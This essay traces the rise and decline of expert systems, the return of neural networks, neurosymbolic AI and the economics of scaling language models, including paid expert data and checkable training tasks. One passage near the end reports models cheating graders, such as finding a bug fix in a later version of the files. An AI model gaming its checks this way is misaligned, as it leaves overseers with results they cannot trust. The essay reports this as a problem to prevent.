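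*Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (Scientific American, 2025, first published in Nature) reports that Google's graph holds more than 500 billion facts and Cyc more than 25 million axioms, and describes Cyc as an inspiration for Google's project. By these figures the graph is about 20,000 times as large, but a fact such as a birthplace is much easier to record than a common-sense rule, because somebody has usually published it already and it has few exceptions.

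Knowledge graphs show that explicit knowledge can be very useful on a large scale. But their builders avoided the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck by collecting facts that were already available, and Google uses its graph to support a search engine, whereas an expert system was supposed to take over part of an expert's judgement.

### New mixtures of rules and learning

In 2025 and 2026 several researchers argued that symbolic AI, the tradition of explicit rules and logic that includes expert systems, was making a comeback. The systems they cited, and some related ones, get their knowledge in very different ways.

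| Type of system | Who or what supplies the knowledge | What does the general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expert system of the 1980s | Experts, through a knowledge engineer | Inference engine |
| Neural network with a symbolic solver | Training data, plus exact rules that people write | Network and solver together |
| Knowledge base drafted by a language model | The model, with experts checking its work | Inference engine |
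| Instruction file for an AI agent | Staff, or another model | Language model |
| Library of formal proofs | Mathematicians, increasingly with help from models | Person or model finds the proof, and a program checks it |

The second row describes most of what researchers call neurosymbolic AI. A leading example is Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems from mathematical olympiads. Its symbolic part works out everything that follows from a diagram by the rules of geometry. If that doesn't solve the problem, a neural network suggests a new point or line to add, and the symbolic part runs again. People wrote the rules into the system, but these were already in textbooks. The hard part is knowing which line to draw, a skill that good students learn from practice and can't easily explain. The network learned it from problems that a program had generated.

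Jiayuan Mao, who recently completed a doctorate at MIT, used a similar division of labour to answer questions about pictures, such as whether a rubber object is behind a green one. A neural network identifies the objects, and a symbolic program works out the answer. In the article that Scientific American reprinted, Mao says that a neural network alone would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy, but that her system needed only a tenth as many. With 7,000 examples, it reached 92 per cent. This is good evidence that explicit reasoning can replace a lot of training data, at least for pictures of simple objects such as balls and cubes.

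But a network can attach the wrong meaning to a term in a correct rule. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, give the example of a car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. The network could learn to classify pedestrians as red lights and still pass every test, because the car must stop in both cases. If engineers then put the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights, the ambulance could drive into a pedestrian. MYCIN avoided this problem because a physician decided whether a finding was present.

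Marra and colleagues also write that symbolic methods are "already central" to the development of the most advanced language models. They mean tools like theorem provers and proof checkers, which a model can use while it works and which developers can use to produce or check training material. These tools can be central without any return of hand-built knowledge, because even a solver that handles millions of variables contains no expert's rules of thumb. If Marra and colleagues are right, developers have kept the reasoning engine, which Feigenbaum considered the less important part of an expert system, and now get most of the knowledge from training data.

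### Can language models write the rules?

If language models could draft a knowledge base cheaply, expert systems might become practical in fields where interviewing experts costs too much. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that most explicit human knowledge is in written texts. Language models can read those texts, unlike the programs of the 1980s. *NL2GenSym* (2025) describes a system in which language models write rules for Soar, a long-running research program for simulating human thought. The system runs the rules in Soar and keeps the best as examples for the next attempt.

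In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2025) built and tested a more conventional expert system. The user chooses a topic, how many related concepts to request at a time, and how many steps to go from the topic. The program queries a language model for concepts and the relations between them, such as "causes", "implies" or "wrote". It then repeats the query for each new concept. With limits of five concepts and two steps, it would make at most 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 queries.

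The program translates the answers into Prolog, a language for logical reasoning, removes duplicates, and checks the syntax. It also keeps the model's explanation next to each relation. A human expert can read and correct the file. Prolog then answers users' questions by backward chaining, as MYCIN did. The language model isn't used at this stage, so it can't introduce new fabrications.

Garrido-Merchán and Puente used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1, both from 2025, to produce knowledge bases on topics such as the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft. When they checked 250 of the facts, 99.2 per cent were correct, which means that two were wrong. To allow for luck in the choice of facts, they calculated a margin of error:

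margin = √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n)

Here n is the number of facts checked and δ is the accepted chance that the margin is too small. With n = 250 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.086, so the true accuracy is probably at least 90.6 per cent. The difference matters when a conclusion depends on several facts. If errors are independent, a chain of ten facts is free of errors 92 per cent of the time when each fact is 99.2 per cent likely to be right, but only 37 per cent of the time when each is 90.6 per cent likely to be right.

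This result is encouraging, but the task was easier than the one knowledge engineers faced, because Lovecraft's books and friendships are well documented. Some of the relations were also hard to get wrong, since the program automatically recorded every new concept as "related to" the one it came from. The test measured how many of the recorded facts were true but not how many important ones were missing, and missing rules had done a lot of damage in XCON's first year.

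An expert still has to check the result. That should take much less time than an interview, but it requires care because errors can be plausible. The paper itself wrongly says that DEC's XCON was written in Prolog. Language models also learn mainly from what people have written, so they are least likely to supply the knowledge that experts never put into words. They may therefore relieve the part of the bottleneck that came from translating documents into rules much more than the part that came from tacit judgement.

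### Instructions for AI agents

Companies are also writing down expertise in a form that looks less like an expert system. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. Users can give it instruction files, often called skills, that explain how to do a certain job. A skill might cover which forms a refund requires or when to ask a manager.

These files avoid one of the worst difficulties of the 1980s. Michalski's group had to extend its rule language before it could use a remark like the plant pathologist's about early leaf loss. The pathologist could write that remark directly in an instruction file. A language model can also interpret many of the documents that Peter Hart had excluded from the knowledge base.

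The disadvantage is that nobody can be sure how the model will apply the sentence. An inference engine applied MYCIN's rules the same way every time and could list the ones it had used. A language model may overlook an instruction or give it too much weight. The instructions would also be useless without the vast amount of knowledge the model already has, so an instruction file is more like a note to a new employee than a knowledge base.

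Even these notes may not stay hand-written for long. *SynAct* (2026) describes a way to produce them from an agent's mistakes. The system collects decisions where two attempts at the same task took different actions and ended differently. An "expert" then reviews all of this evidence, identifies recurring mistakes, counts how many cases each one explains, and writes a convention of two to four lines to prevent the main ones. This is close to what a knowledge engineer did with failed test cases, but the paper measures the expert's work in "invocations", which suggests the expert is another model.

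### Libraries of formal proofs

Mathematics is probably the best example of a real revival of hand-built knowledge. Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions and proofs that a computer can check step by step. Volunteers have built a large library of mathematics in it, and each new theorem can rely on earlier ones. Marra and colleagues mention AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, and AI agents that use Lean as prominent examples of combining neural networks with symbolic checking.

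Such a library avoids the maintenance problems that changing products caused for XCON, because a proved theorem stays true. A new theorem also can't break an old one, whereas a new rule in XCON could break an old rule without anyone noticing. Maintainers still have to do the ordinary software work of reorganising the library and keeping it working with new versions of Lean.

These advantages depend on the subject. Mathematicians can state exactly what a theorem means, and a program can decide whether a proof is valid, but physicians cannot do the same for their impression that a patient is seriously ill. The library records finished proofs but leaves out most of what mathematicians know about finding them. In a system like AlphaProof, that skill comes from the neural network.

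### Marcus's case for a return

Gary Marcus has argued for decades that AI needs symbolic methods. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he writes that neural networks learn well but generalise poorly, and that symbolic systems have the opposite strengths. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), an academic paper he wrote with Vaishak Belle of the University of Edinburgh, argues that scaling is not enough and that neurosymbolic methods are the most promising path to reliable reasoning.

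Marcus's boldest claim concerns Claude Code, a software-writing agent from the AI company Anthropic. After its source code leaked, he pointed in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* to a central file of 3,167 lines, much of it one large if-then structure with 486 branch points, nested up to 12 levels deep. He wrote that "the paradigm has changed," arguing that Anthropic had turned to classical AI because a language model alone was too erratic, and that this, not scaling, made Claude Code better.

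Marcus is right that language models often work better with conventional software around them, but he offers no comparison that separates the software's contribution from the model's. To find out how much the if-then structure matters, someone would have to run the same model with a much simpler program around it, and then run Claude Code with a weaker model. Without such a test, Claude Code's quality could just as well come from the model.

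If-then statements also prove little, because almost all software contains them. From Marcus's account, Claude Code's file sounds much more like the payroll program that Bobrow and colleagues described, with its fixed sequence of steps, than like MYCIN. He doesn't indicate that anyone interviewed expert programmers and wrote down how they work. He also counts any system that runs code as partly symbolic, and by that standard symbolic AI never went away.

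The chess program Stockfish shows how symbolic methods can survive without much hand-built expertise. Scientific American cites it as evidence for symbolic AI because it combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. For years, Stockfish also evaluated positions with a formula that contained much human chess knowledge, such as the value of a well-placed knight. Its developers removed that formula in 2023 because the network evaluated positions better. The program still uses search and the rules of chess, but little of the experts' advice.

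Some leading researchers go further and doubt that symbolic additions help at all. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, told Nature that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has called neurosymbolic approaches incompatible with how neural networks learn. Mao's results and AlphaGeometry suggest that doubt is too sweeping. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT who supervised Mao's doctorate, will use anything that improves her robots, including symbolic methods, but thinks Cyc's attempt to turn common sense into mathematics was almost certainly a bad idea.

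Marcus has more support in researchers' expectations. In a 2025 survey by the AI association AAAI, 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Most also expected a large symbolic element to be necessary. Academic papers on neurosymbolic AI have multiplied since about 2021. The survey had 475 respondents, though, and it measured what they thought would be needed rather than what they were working on or what investors were funding.

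If those researchers are right, symbolic reasoning could regain a central role in AI. Hand-built knowledge probably would not, because most of the new systems use symbols to reason and check, and learn as much of the rest as they can. Mao hopes future systems will invent their own symbols and rules, including some that no human expert knows.

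## Why did neural networks come back when expert systems did not?

Neural networks lost favour around 1970 and again in the 1990s, yet they now have the central role in AI that expert systems never regained. A long period out of favour therefore does not prove that an approach is finished. The most common explanation is that neural networks lacked computation and data, which later became cheap, while expert systems lacked skilled human labour, which remained expensive.

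### Two declines and two revivals

Each connection between the units of a neural network has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers for a set of examples. Frank Rosenblatt built the best-known early neural network, the Perceptron, in the late 1950s with military money. It had a 400-pixel camera, a layer of 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. Thomas Haigh writes in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that Rosenblatt was at first as prominent as the four men people now remember as the founders of AI.

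In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of networks with a single layer of weights. Such a network adds up weighted evidence and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. Suppose it should output "yes" for a picture with a circle or a square, but "no" for a picture with both or neither. The circle alone has to raise the total past the threshold, and so does the square. Together they raise it even further, so the network wrongly outputs "yes" for a picture with both.

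A second layer of weights removes this limit, but researchers did not yet have an established way to train one. Many took the book as proof that the whole approach was dead, but Papert (1988) later wrote that it had shown much less. His account, also in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, is an allegory in which supporters of symbolic programs attack neural networks to keep DARPA's research money for themselves.

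The rest of AI did well while neural networks were out of favor. Haigh reports in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that one of the field's main societies grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Neural networks had lost their place to a growing rival. When expert systems later declined, the reputation of AI as a whole fell with them.

The first revival came in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an article in *Nature* on backpropagation. This method calculates how much each weight in a network of several layers contributed to an error, then changes every weight slightly to reduce it. Bell Labs used it to read handwritten digits, starting with postal codes, and by 1996 the technology was in commercial cheque-reading machines.

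Interest soon faded again because networks with many layers proved very hard to train. Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher and himself a sceptic, recalled in Communications of the ACM a joke from this period. According to the joke, having "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chances of acceptance at NIPS, a conference originally devoted to the subject. Hinton in Toronto, Yann LeCun in New York, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and a few others kept working on neural networks.

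### The statistical methods that led in between

Between the decline of expert systems and the return of neural networks, many AI researchers turned to probability. This shift, in the 1990s, followed Judea Pearl's 1988 book on Bayesian networks (also called belief networks), which Heckerman and Shortliffe preferred to certainty factors. The standard textbook of 1995, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, emphasized probabilistic methods and gave neural networks one of its 27 chapters.

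Speech recognition is a clear case of learned models displacing hand-written rules. In the 1970s most researchers thought a program needed knowledge of the world to process language. Haigh remembers two sentences from his student days, "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". To tell that "flies" is a verb in the first and part of a noun in the second, a program apparently had to know that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. Lenat's team later tried to write down millions of such facts.

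Fred Jelinek's group at IBM avoided the problem by counting how often one word follows another in a large body of text. In an example with invented numbers, the last word was "blood", and the next sound fits "text" with a probability of 0.5 and "test" with a probability of 0.4. In the training text, "test" follows "blood" once in 50 times and "text" follows it once in 100,000. The program multiplies the two probabilities, which gives 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 for "test" and 0.5 × 0.00001 = 0.000005 for "text". It chooses "test", although nobody has written a rule about blood tests.

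Large collections of machine-readable text were rare before the web. According to Communications of the ACM, IBM's best source was 100 million words of legal documents that the company had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust suits. Jelinek joked that IBM's system improved every time he fired a linguist. By 1984 it could reliably recognise a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe needed all night to process each sentence.

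By about 1992, statistical methods had replaced hand-written rules in mainstream research on parsing, or working out the grammar of a sentence. By the end of the decade, people could dictate to an ordinary personal computer and get a usable transcript.

Machine translation also advanced by using existing data. Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum meeting that AI's computational linguists had failed to solve translation, and that the solution came from huge numbers of existing translations, such as Canada's official documents in English and French. Herb Schorr added that IBM had been working with the Canadian texts in the late 1980s. Like the transcribed IBM legal files that helped Jelinek, those texts had been produced for other purposes.

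Learning had begun to replace rules well before neural networks returned, since Jelinek's models were statistical models rather than neural networks. Neural networks then displaced the older statistical models. In 2009 Hinton and two students spent a few months at Microsoft and matched a speech system the company had been developing for more than ten years.

### The image-recognition result of 2012

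The result that did most to restore neural networks came from a competition based on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million pictures assembled by Fei-Fei Li's group. Entrants trained programs on about 1.2 million of the pictures, and the programs then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each picture, and the organisers counted an error only if all five were wrong.

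In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network now called AlexNet in the ImageNet competition. Its error rate was 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that the winning entry averaged the answers of seven networks, two of which had trained on a larger part of ImageNet. Without those two the error rate was 16.4 per cent, and a single network without the extra pictures had an error rate of 18.2 per cent, which would still have won easily.

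*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rates over the following years, and uses the 16.4 per cent figure for AlexNet:

| Year | Winner | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A system without deep learning | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

A trained person gets about 5 per cent of the pictures wrong. The organisers changed some of the categories before 2012, but *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) treats results from before and after the change as comparable because the number of categories and training pictures stayed the same.

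Malik, who attended the workshop where AlexNet's creators presented their results, recalled that everyone was impressed but many doubted that other groups could repeat the success or extend it to other tasks. Within a year or two, other groups had done both. XCON had similarly impressed people around 1980, but another company could not reuse XCON's rules to configure a different product.

### Which inputs became cheap?

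In a 2017 reprint of their AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues say that the neural networks of the 1980s had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". Malik traces the later supply of both to developments outside AI. People uploaded their photographs to websites such as Flickr, which gave researchers millions of pictures. The video-game industry paid for the development of graphics chips, which happened to suit neural networks. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two of these chips.

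An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose an expert system needs 10,000 rules, and each takes four hours of skilled work. That makes 40,000 hours, or 20 person-years, whether the project starts in 1987 or 2007. At $50 an hour, the work costs $2 million in either year if wages rise only with inflation. Now suppose a neural network needs $2 million worth of computation in 1987, and the price of computation halves every two years. By 2007 the price has halved ten times, so the same computation costs $2 million divided by 2¹⁰ (1,024), or about $1,950.

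Real projects differed from this example. XCON's developers needed about a week for each finished rule, and computer prices did not fall at a perfectly steady rate. But better interviewing tools could not have closed such a gap. A tool that halved the time per rule would give a one-time saving equal to two years of falling computer prices. The assumed rate is realistic. Reid Smith told the Computer History Museum meeting that computing power had risen by four orders of magnitude, even before specialised chips. That increase takes about 27 years if power doubles every two years.

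Expert systems benefited from cheaper computation too, but it did not start a new boom for them. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the cheap computers that replaced expert systems' special hardware later helped neural networks. If skilled labour was the real limit on expert systems, one would expect this difference.

An approach also has to turn extra computation into better results on problems people care about, so cheap inputs alone are not enough. Genetic algorithms, which start with many candidate solutions and repeatedly recombine the best ones, were also fashionable in the 1990s. They could use as much computation as anyone gave them, but they never gained the central role in AI.

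Neural networks also needed human work. Li's group paid people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the ImageNet pictures. At ten seconds each, the 14 million pictures would have taken about 39,000 hours to label, almost as long as the 10,000 rules in the example. So the shortage cannot have been of human labour in general.

The human work that neural networks needed was easier to divide among many people than the work of building expert systems. Thousands of people without special training could label pictures at the same time, and one person's label did not interfere with another's. Writing rules for an expert system took the time of experts and knowledge engineers, who were scarce, and every new rule had to work alongside the existing ones. Cycorp found that larger teams usually produced less.

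### The gold bar and the gold dust

Feigenbaum told the museum meeting that when his team questioned a doctor, "we wanted a gold bar; we didn't want gold dust." The gold bar was the doctor's expertise in one piece, including the rules behind good judgements. The gold dust was a mass of labelled examples, each worth very little, and he said a learning program needs about 100,000 of them.

One of the systems Feigenbaum's team built, for lung disease, had about 400 rules and drew on about 215 cases. Peter Friedland pointed out that 215 diagnoses would have been far too few without the doctor's explanation of each one. Feigenbaum compared the lung system with a program for skin diseases, described in *Nature*, that learned from photographs labelled only with the name of the condition. He said the skin program made better diagnoses than doctors did.

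An explanation makes each case much more valuable, but it takes an expert's time and can include only what the expert is able to put into words. Denny Brown gave the example of people who are very good at sorting newly hatched chicks by sex but can't say what they look for. They train beginners by letting them guess and telling them whether they were right, which is much like how a neural network learns. Labelled examples can therefore pass on skills that an interview would miss, as the soybean experiment of 1980 had already suggested.

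Smith said that none of the 1980s projects he worked on had enough labelled examples, even for the methods available in 2018, and Feigenbaum said the same about his own projects. Smith explained that they did not simply collect more because there was practically no internet to gather them from. He also mentioned the growth of storage and of free software libraries, which spare researchers from writing everything themselves.

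XCON came closest to having enough data, since it had reportedly processed 80,000 orders by 1986. But XCON itself had produced the configurations for those orders, so a network trained on them would have learned mostly to imitate XCON's rules, including the wrong ones, unless people had corrected the mistakes first.

### The "Bitter Lesson" and its critics

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that a broader pattern runs through 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough eventually comes from a method that uses large amounts of computation to search through possibilities or learn. Sutton thinks the main reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers plan as if the amount available to them were fixed.

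His examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on very deep search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. About 20 years later, Go programs also succeeded through search, combined with learning from games they played against themselves.

Sutton does not discuss expert systems, but they fit his pattern, since built-in knowledge brought them quick success and then became a burden. But chess and Go are unusually favourable examples, because a program can use computation to generate as much data as it needs by playing against itself. A medical program cannot learn which drug cures an infection this way, so cheap computation would have done little for it without records of real patients. The lack of data therefore matters more to the history of expert systems than Sutton's essay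 suggests.

A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that successful learning systems still contain a great deal of human design. His main example was the convolutional network, the type used in AlexNet. It applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture because its designers knew that an object can appear anywhere. Without this, a network would have to learn to recognise a cat separately in each part of the picture.

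AlexNet's first layer shows roughly how many weights this saves. It has 96 filters, each with 11 × 11 × 3 weights, for a total of 34,848. If each of the layer's 290,400 units had its own weight for each of the 150,528 input values, the layer would have about 44 billion weights to learn. Nobody would build such a layer, but the comparison shows how much one piece of human knowledge can reduce what a network has to learn. Krizhevsky and colleagues make the same point when they write that their model needs "lots of prior knowledge to compensate for all the data we do not have".

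Beren (2020), in *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson*, argued that no amount of computation then available would let a plain 1990s network classify ImageNet. Newer methods also need less and less computation to match AlexNet, and that improvement cannot be due to cheaper chips. If Beren is right, much of the progress came from people inventing structures that could use the extra computation.

These critics are right that human ingenuity remained essential, but the kind they describe takes much less work per piece of knowledge than writing rules. The assumption that an object can appear anywhere in an image holds for all 1,000 categories and many other vision problems, so designers had to build it in only once. A rule about connecting disk drives doesn't help with choosing cables, so someone has to write another rule for that.

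Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to claim that a system learns by itself when people have put what it should learn into the training data as labels. He wants comparisons to include the total cost of each approach, including labels, design and electricity. By that measure, the advantage of learning is smaller than the thousandfold fall in the example, which covers only computation. But expert systems had no equivalent to cheap labelling by untrained people.

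### Could anyone have known this in 1987?

The expert-systems part of the explanation was available at the time. Feigenbaum had named acquiring knowledge as an important problem in 1977, and Sato told him in 1987 that it was too hard. Tom Gruber, then a graduate student, was among those who argued that machines should learn directly from experts instead of relying on programmers to write rules. In *Knowledge Acquisition*, on his website, he now gives the difficulty of acquiring knowledge as the main reason expert systems did not become widespread. Anyone could also see that computers, unlike experts, were getting cheaper every year.

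Krizhevsky and colleagues write that many researchers had wrongly concluded that neural networks with many layers were too difficult to train, and that the real reason became clear only 20 years later. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a mentor told Li in 2007, a few months into the ImageNet project, that she had taken the idea "way too far". She recalls that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data". An observer in 1987 could hardly have counted on more data helping when experts still doubted its value in 2007.

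Even in 2018, Feigenbaum was not sure that machine learning could have replaced interviews with experts in the 1970s and 1980s if the later methods had been available. "I don't know," he told the Computer History Museum meeting. His reason was that nobody had properly worked out why networks with many layers succeed.

A careful observer in 1987 could therefore have predicted that expert systems would stay expensive unless someone found another source of knowledge, and that approaches limited by computing power would have a better chance later. But these predictions would not have been enough to pick neural networks over genetic algorithms or Bayesian networks.

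People also looked for the decisive inputs only after they knew which approach had won, and with only two cases, other explanations fit as well. One is that expert systems had been tested thoroughly by the 1990s, with thousands of systems in use and billions of dollars behind the wider boom, while large neural networks had never had enough data and computation to be tested fairly. This is compatible with the explanation based on inputs, and it implies that the disappointment of the 1980s was much stronger evidence against expert systems than the disappointment of 1969 was against neural networks. Speech and translation make the explanation based on inputs more convincing, because learned models overtook hand-written rules there too once enough data and computation were available, using a different technique.

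### Could language models remove the limit now?

Language models that write rules could automate much of the work of acquiring knowledge. If a model drafted the 10,000 rules in the earlier example and an expert spent ten minutes checking each one, the skilled work would fall from 40,000 hours to about 1,700. Even if a careful check took an hour, it would fall to 10,000. With either saving, many projects that nobody would have paid for in the 1980s would become affordable.

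The remaining work still takes skilled people's time, which does not halve in price every two years. To remove this limit completely, models would have to check the rules reliably and supply knowledge that experts had never written down.

A model that could do all this would already contain most of the knowledge in the rules, so for many purposes people could ask it for the answer directly. A separate set of rules would be worth having where an organisation needs consistent decisions and a record of the reasons, as in tax or benefits. Making rules easier to write could therefore bring expert systems back into wider use, but it would not restore their central role, because the knowledge would come from the language model.

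## What would this precedent imply if the scaling of language models stalled?

Language models now have the central role in AI that expert systems had in the mid-1980s. Many forecasts of very powerful AI assume that language models will keep improving as companies scale them by adding computation, data and parameters (the adjustable weights in the network). Scaling would stall if adding more of these inputs brought little improvement. A stall might be temporary, like the two long declines from which neural networks recovered, or permanent, like the decline of expert systems.

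### The argument in steps

1. Expert systems had the central role in AI in the 1980s.
2. They met a limit, the cost of getting knowledge from people, that more money did not remove.
3. They never regained the central role, although companies kept using them.
4. Language models could meet a comparable limit.
5. A stall in scaling might therefore end this route to machine intelligence and not merely delay it.

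One objection to the first step is that expert systems never led AI on anything like the present scale. Companies now invest far more in AI than they did in the 1980s, and Senator reports that 78 per cent of organisations use it for at least one function. Some of the richest companies in the world supply today's hardware, whereas small companies made most of the Lisp machines. Investment on this scale can fund many more attempts to get around a limit. But some of the demand may be as exploratory as it was in the 1980s, since Senator also cites a finding by MIT's NANDA project that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots are failing.

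One objection to the second step, which Gill's survey supports, is that poor management rather than a technical limit ended most expert systems. The objection would be more convincing if better-managed successors had found a way to acquire knowledge with little labor. None did, and Cyc ran into the same problem despite forty years of patient work.

Expert systems never regained their central role in AI, but neural networks recovered, which is a reason to doubt that language models would lose their own role for good. If neural networks came back because the inputs they needed became cheap, a stall caused by a shortage of computation would probably be temporary, while one caused by a shortage of skilled human work would more closely resemble the collapse of expert systems.

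The last step also assumes that the stall has a technical cause. Senator warns that companies racing one another could release systems they do not understand and cause a disaster, which would bring heavy regulation and cut off funding. Scaling would then stop even if it still worked, and companies could resume it later.

### Will the text run out?

A language model first learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. People wrote most of this text for other purposes, so AI companies got the knowledge in it without interviewing anyone. But the supply is finite. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the stock of usable public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and projected that models would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

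The date when training text runs out depends on how quickly computation grows. According to a rule that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, a company with more computation should enlarge the model and its training text in equal proportion. The computation needed is proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text, so training on ten times as much text takes a hundred times as much computation. A company that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens is using a twentieth of the whole stock of text, so it could use 20 × 20 = 400 times as much computation before running out. If its computation grew fourfold every year, that would take a little over four years.

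*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) argues that the shift has begun, and that the next stage of scaling needs ten times as much data as is available. It proposes SynPro, a method that generates new training text from existing human text so that a model learns more from the same material. One experiment used 0.8 billion tokens of human text and a model with 400 million parameters. The text was less than a hundred-thousandth of the stock that Villalobos and colleagues estimated, so it is unclear whether the method would work for the largest models.

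A shortage of text would resemble the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck because progress would again depend on how fast people can write. But expert systems reached their limit after a few thousand rules, while language models would by then have learned from most of what people have published, and would keep what they had learned.

### Paying experts again

AI companies already buy knowledge that they cannot find on the web. They pay doctors, people with PhDs and other experts to write questions, answers and examples of their reasoning. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge calls this "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era" and argues that much of the recent improvement in language models came from better data. He puts the yearly revenue of two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at about $1 billion each, mostly from large AI companies as far as he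 can tell.

His best example is Qwen3, a 2025 model that has almost the same design as the older Llama 2 but performs far better, which he attributes almost entirely to its training data. He admits that he has no detailed evidence for his general claim. To get some, he suggests training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on data from each of those years, with the same amount of computation, to see which change matters more.

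Experts now also write tasks for models to practise on. In January 2026 Barber and Denain described the market for these tasks for the research group Epoch AI, using information from 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers. A supplier might build a copy of a spreadsheet program and write hundreds of tasks for it, such as making a table of revenue by region. Each task comes with a grader, which may be a program that compares the result with a correct answer, or another language model that applies written criteria.

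Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few very complex ones cost $20,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on these environments over a year. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, not counting the cost of the simulated software.

A task for a model to practice on is not much cheaper than a rule in XCON, which would have cost about $1,900 at $100,000 per person-year. An XCON rule helped one company configure one family of products, whereas practice on a task changes a model that millions of people may use, and can also improve the model's work on similar tasks.

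Managing the experts is still hard. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was easier than checking their work, and one worried that contractors were secretly using language models to do the work. But expert work is still a small part of the cost of AI. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computation for research and development in 2026.

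Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, sees this spending as a bad sign. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he reasons that if models were about to learn on the job as people do, nobody would need to teach them spreadsheets in advance, and that if they are not, general machine intelligence is not imminent. He describes a biologist whose job includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI company could easily train a model to do this, but every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and most jobs require hundreds of such small judgements. Millidge also expects progress to take longer because models need so much specially prepared practice.

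The same facts can be read more optimistically. AI companies can identify a valuable skill that their models lack, pay for tasks that teach it, include those tasks in the next round of training, and then move on to another skill. This could automate a large share of work even if models never learned as efficiently as people. The process would speed up if training on many skills made new ones easier to learn, or if models took over writing the tasks.

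Lenat hoped for a similar acceleration with Cyc, and it never came, but language models at least do some things that nobody trained them to do. It would be useful to measure the cost of teaching a model each additional skill. The comparison with expert systems fails if this cost falls steadily, but if it stays level, companies will have to buy skills one at a time, much as DEC bought rules.

### Tasks that a program can check

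When a program can check the answers, a model can train on problems without an expert explaining how to solve them. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, described this kind of training as the major new stage of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Suppose the task is to fix an error in a program, and the grader runs a set of tests. The model makes 64 attempts, and three of them pass. Training then adjusts the weights to make what the model did in those three attempts more likely. If all 64 attempts had failed, or all had passed, the model would have learned nothing because no attempt would have scored better than another.

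The model therefore has to succeed occasionally before it can improve. If it has a 2 per cent chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73 per cent. With 128 attempts it is about 92 per cent. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that models could already solve at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time. Models usually get this starting ability from training on human text, so the new method still depends on that training.

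This kind of training can therefore teach skills that experts cannot put into words. To train a model to configure computers, an engineer at DEC would need a program that recognised a working configuration, rather than rules for where to put each disk drive. Such a program is usually easier to write than the rules, and the model could learn its own way of producing a working configuration.

But writing the grader also takes knowledge. A model that is supposed to fix a program may instead find the fix in a later version of the same files. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered such cheating the most important problem to prevent, and said that preventing it takes many rounds of correction. Some results are also hard to check. Two programs may pass the same tests even when one is much better designed, and a doctor may have to wait months to find out whether a treatment worked. Automatic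 checking therefore reduces the dependence on experts most in mathematics and programming, and much less in fields where good answers are slow or difficult to recognise.

A stall in the scaling of base models might not stop progress. According to the analysts' newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its improvements came from later stages of training. Someone who had watched only the base models could have concluded that progress had stopped.

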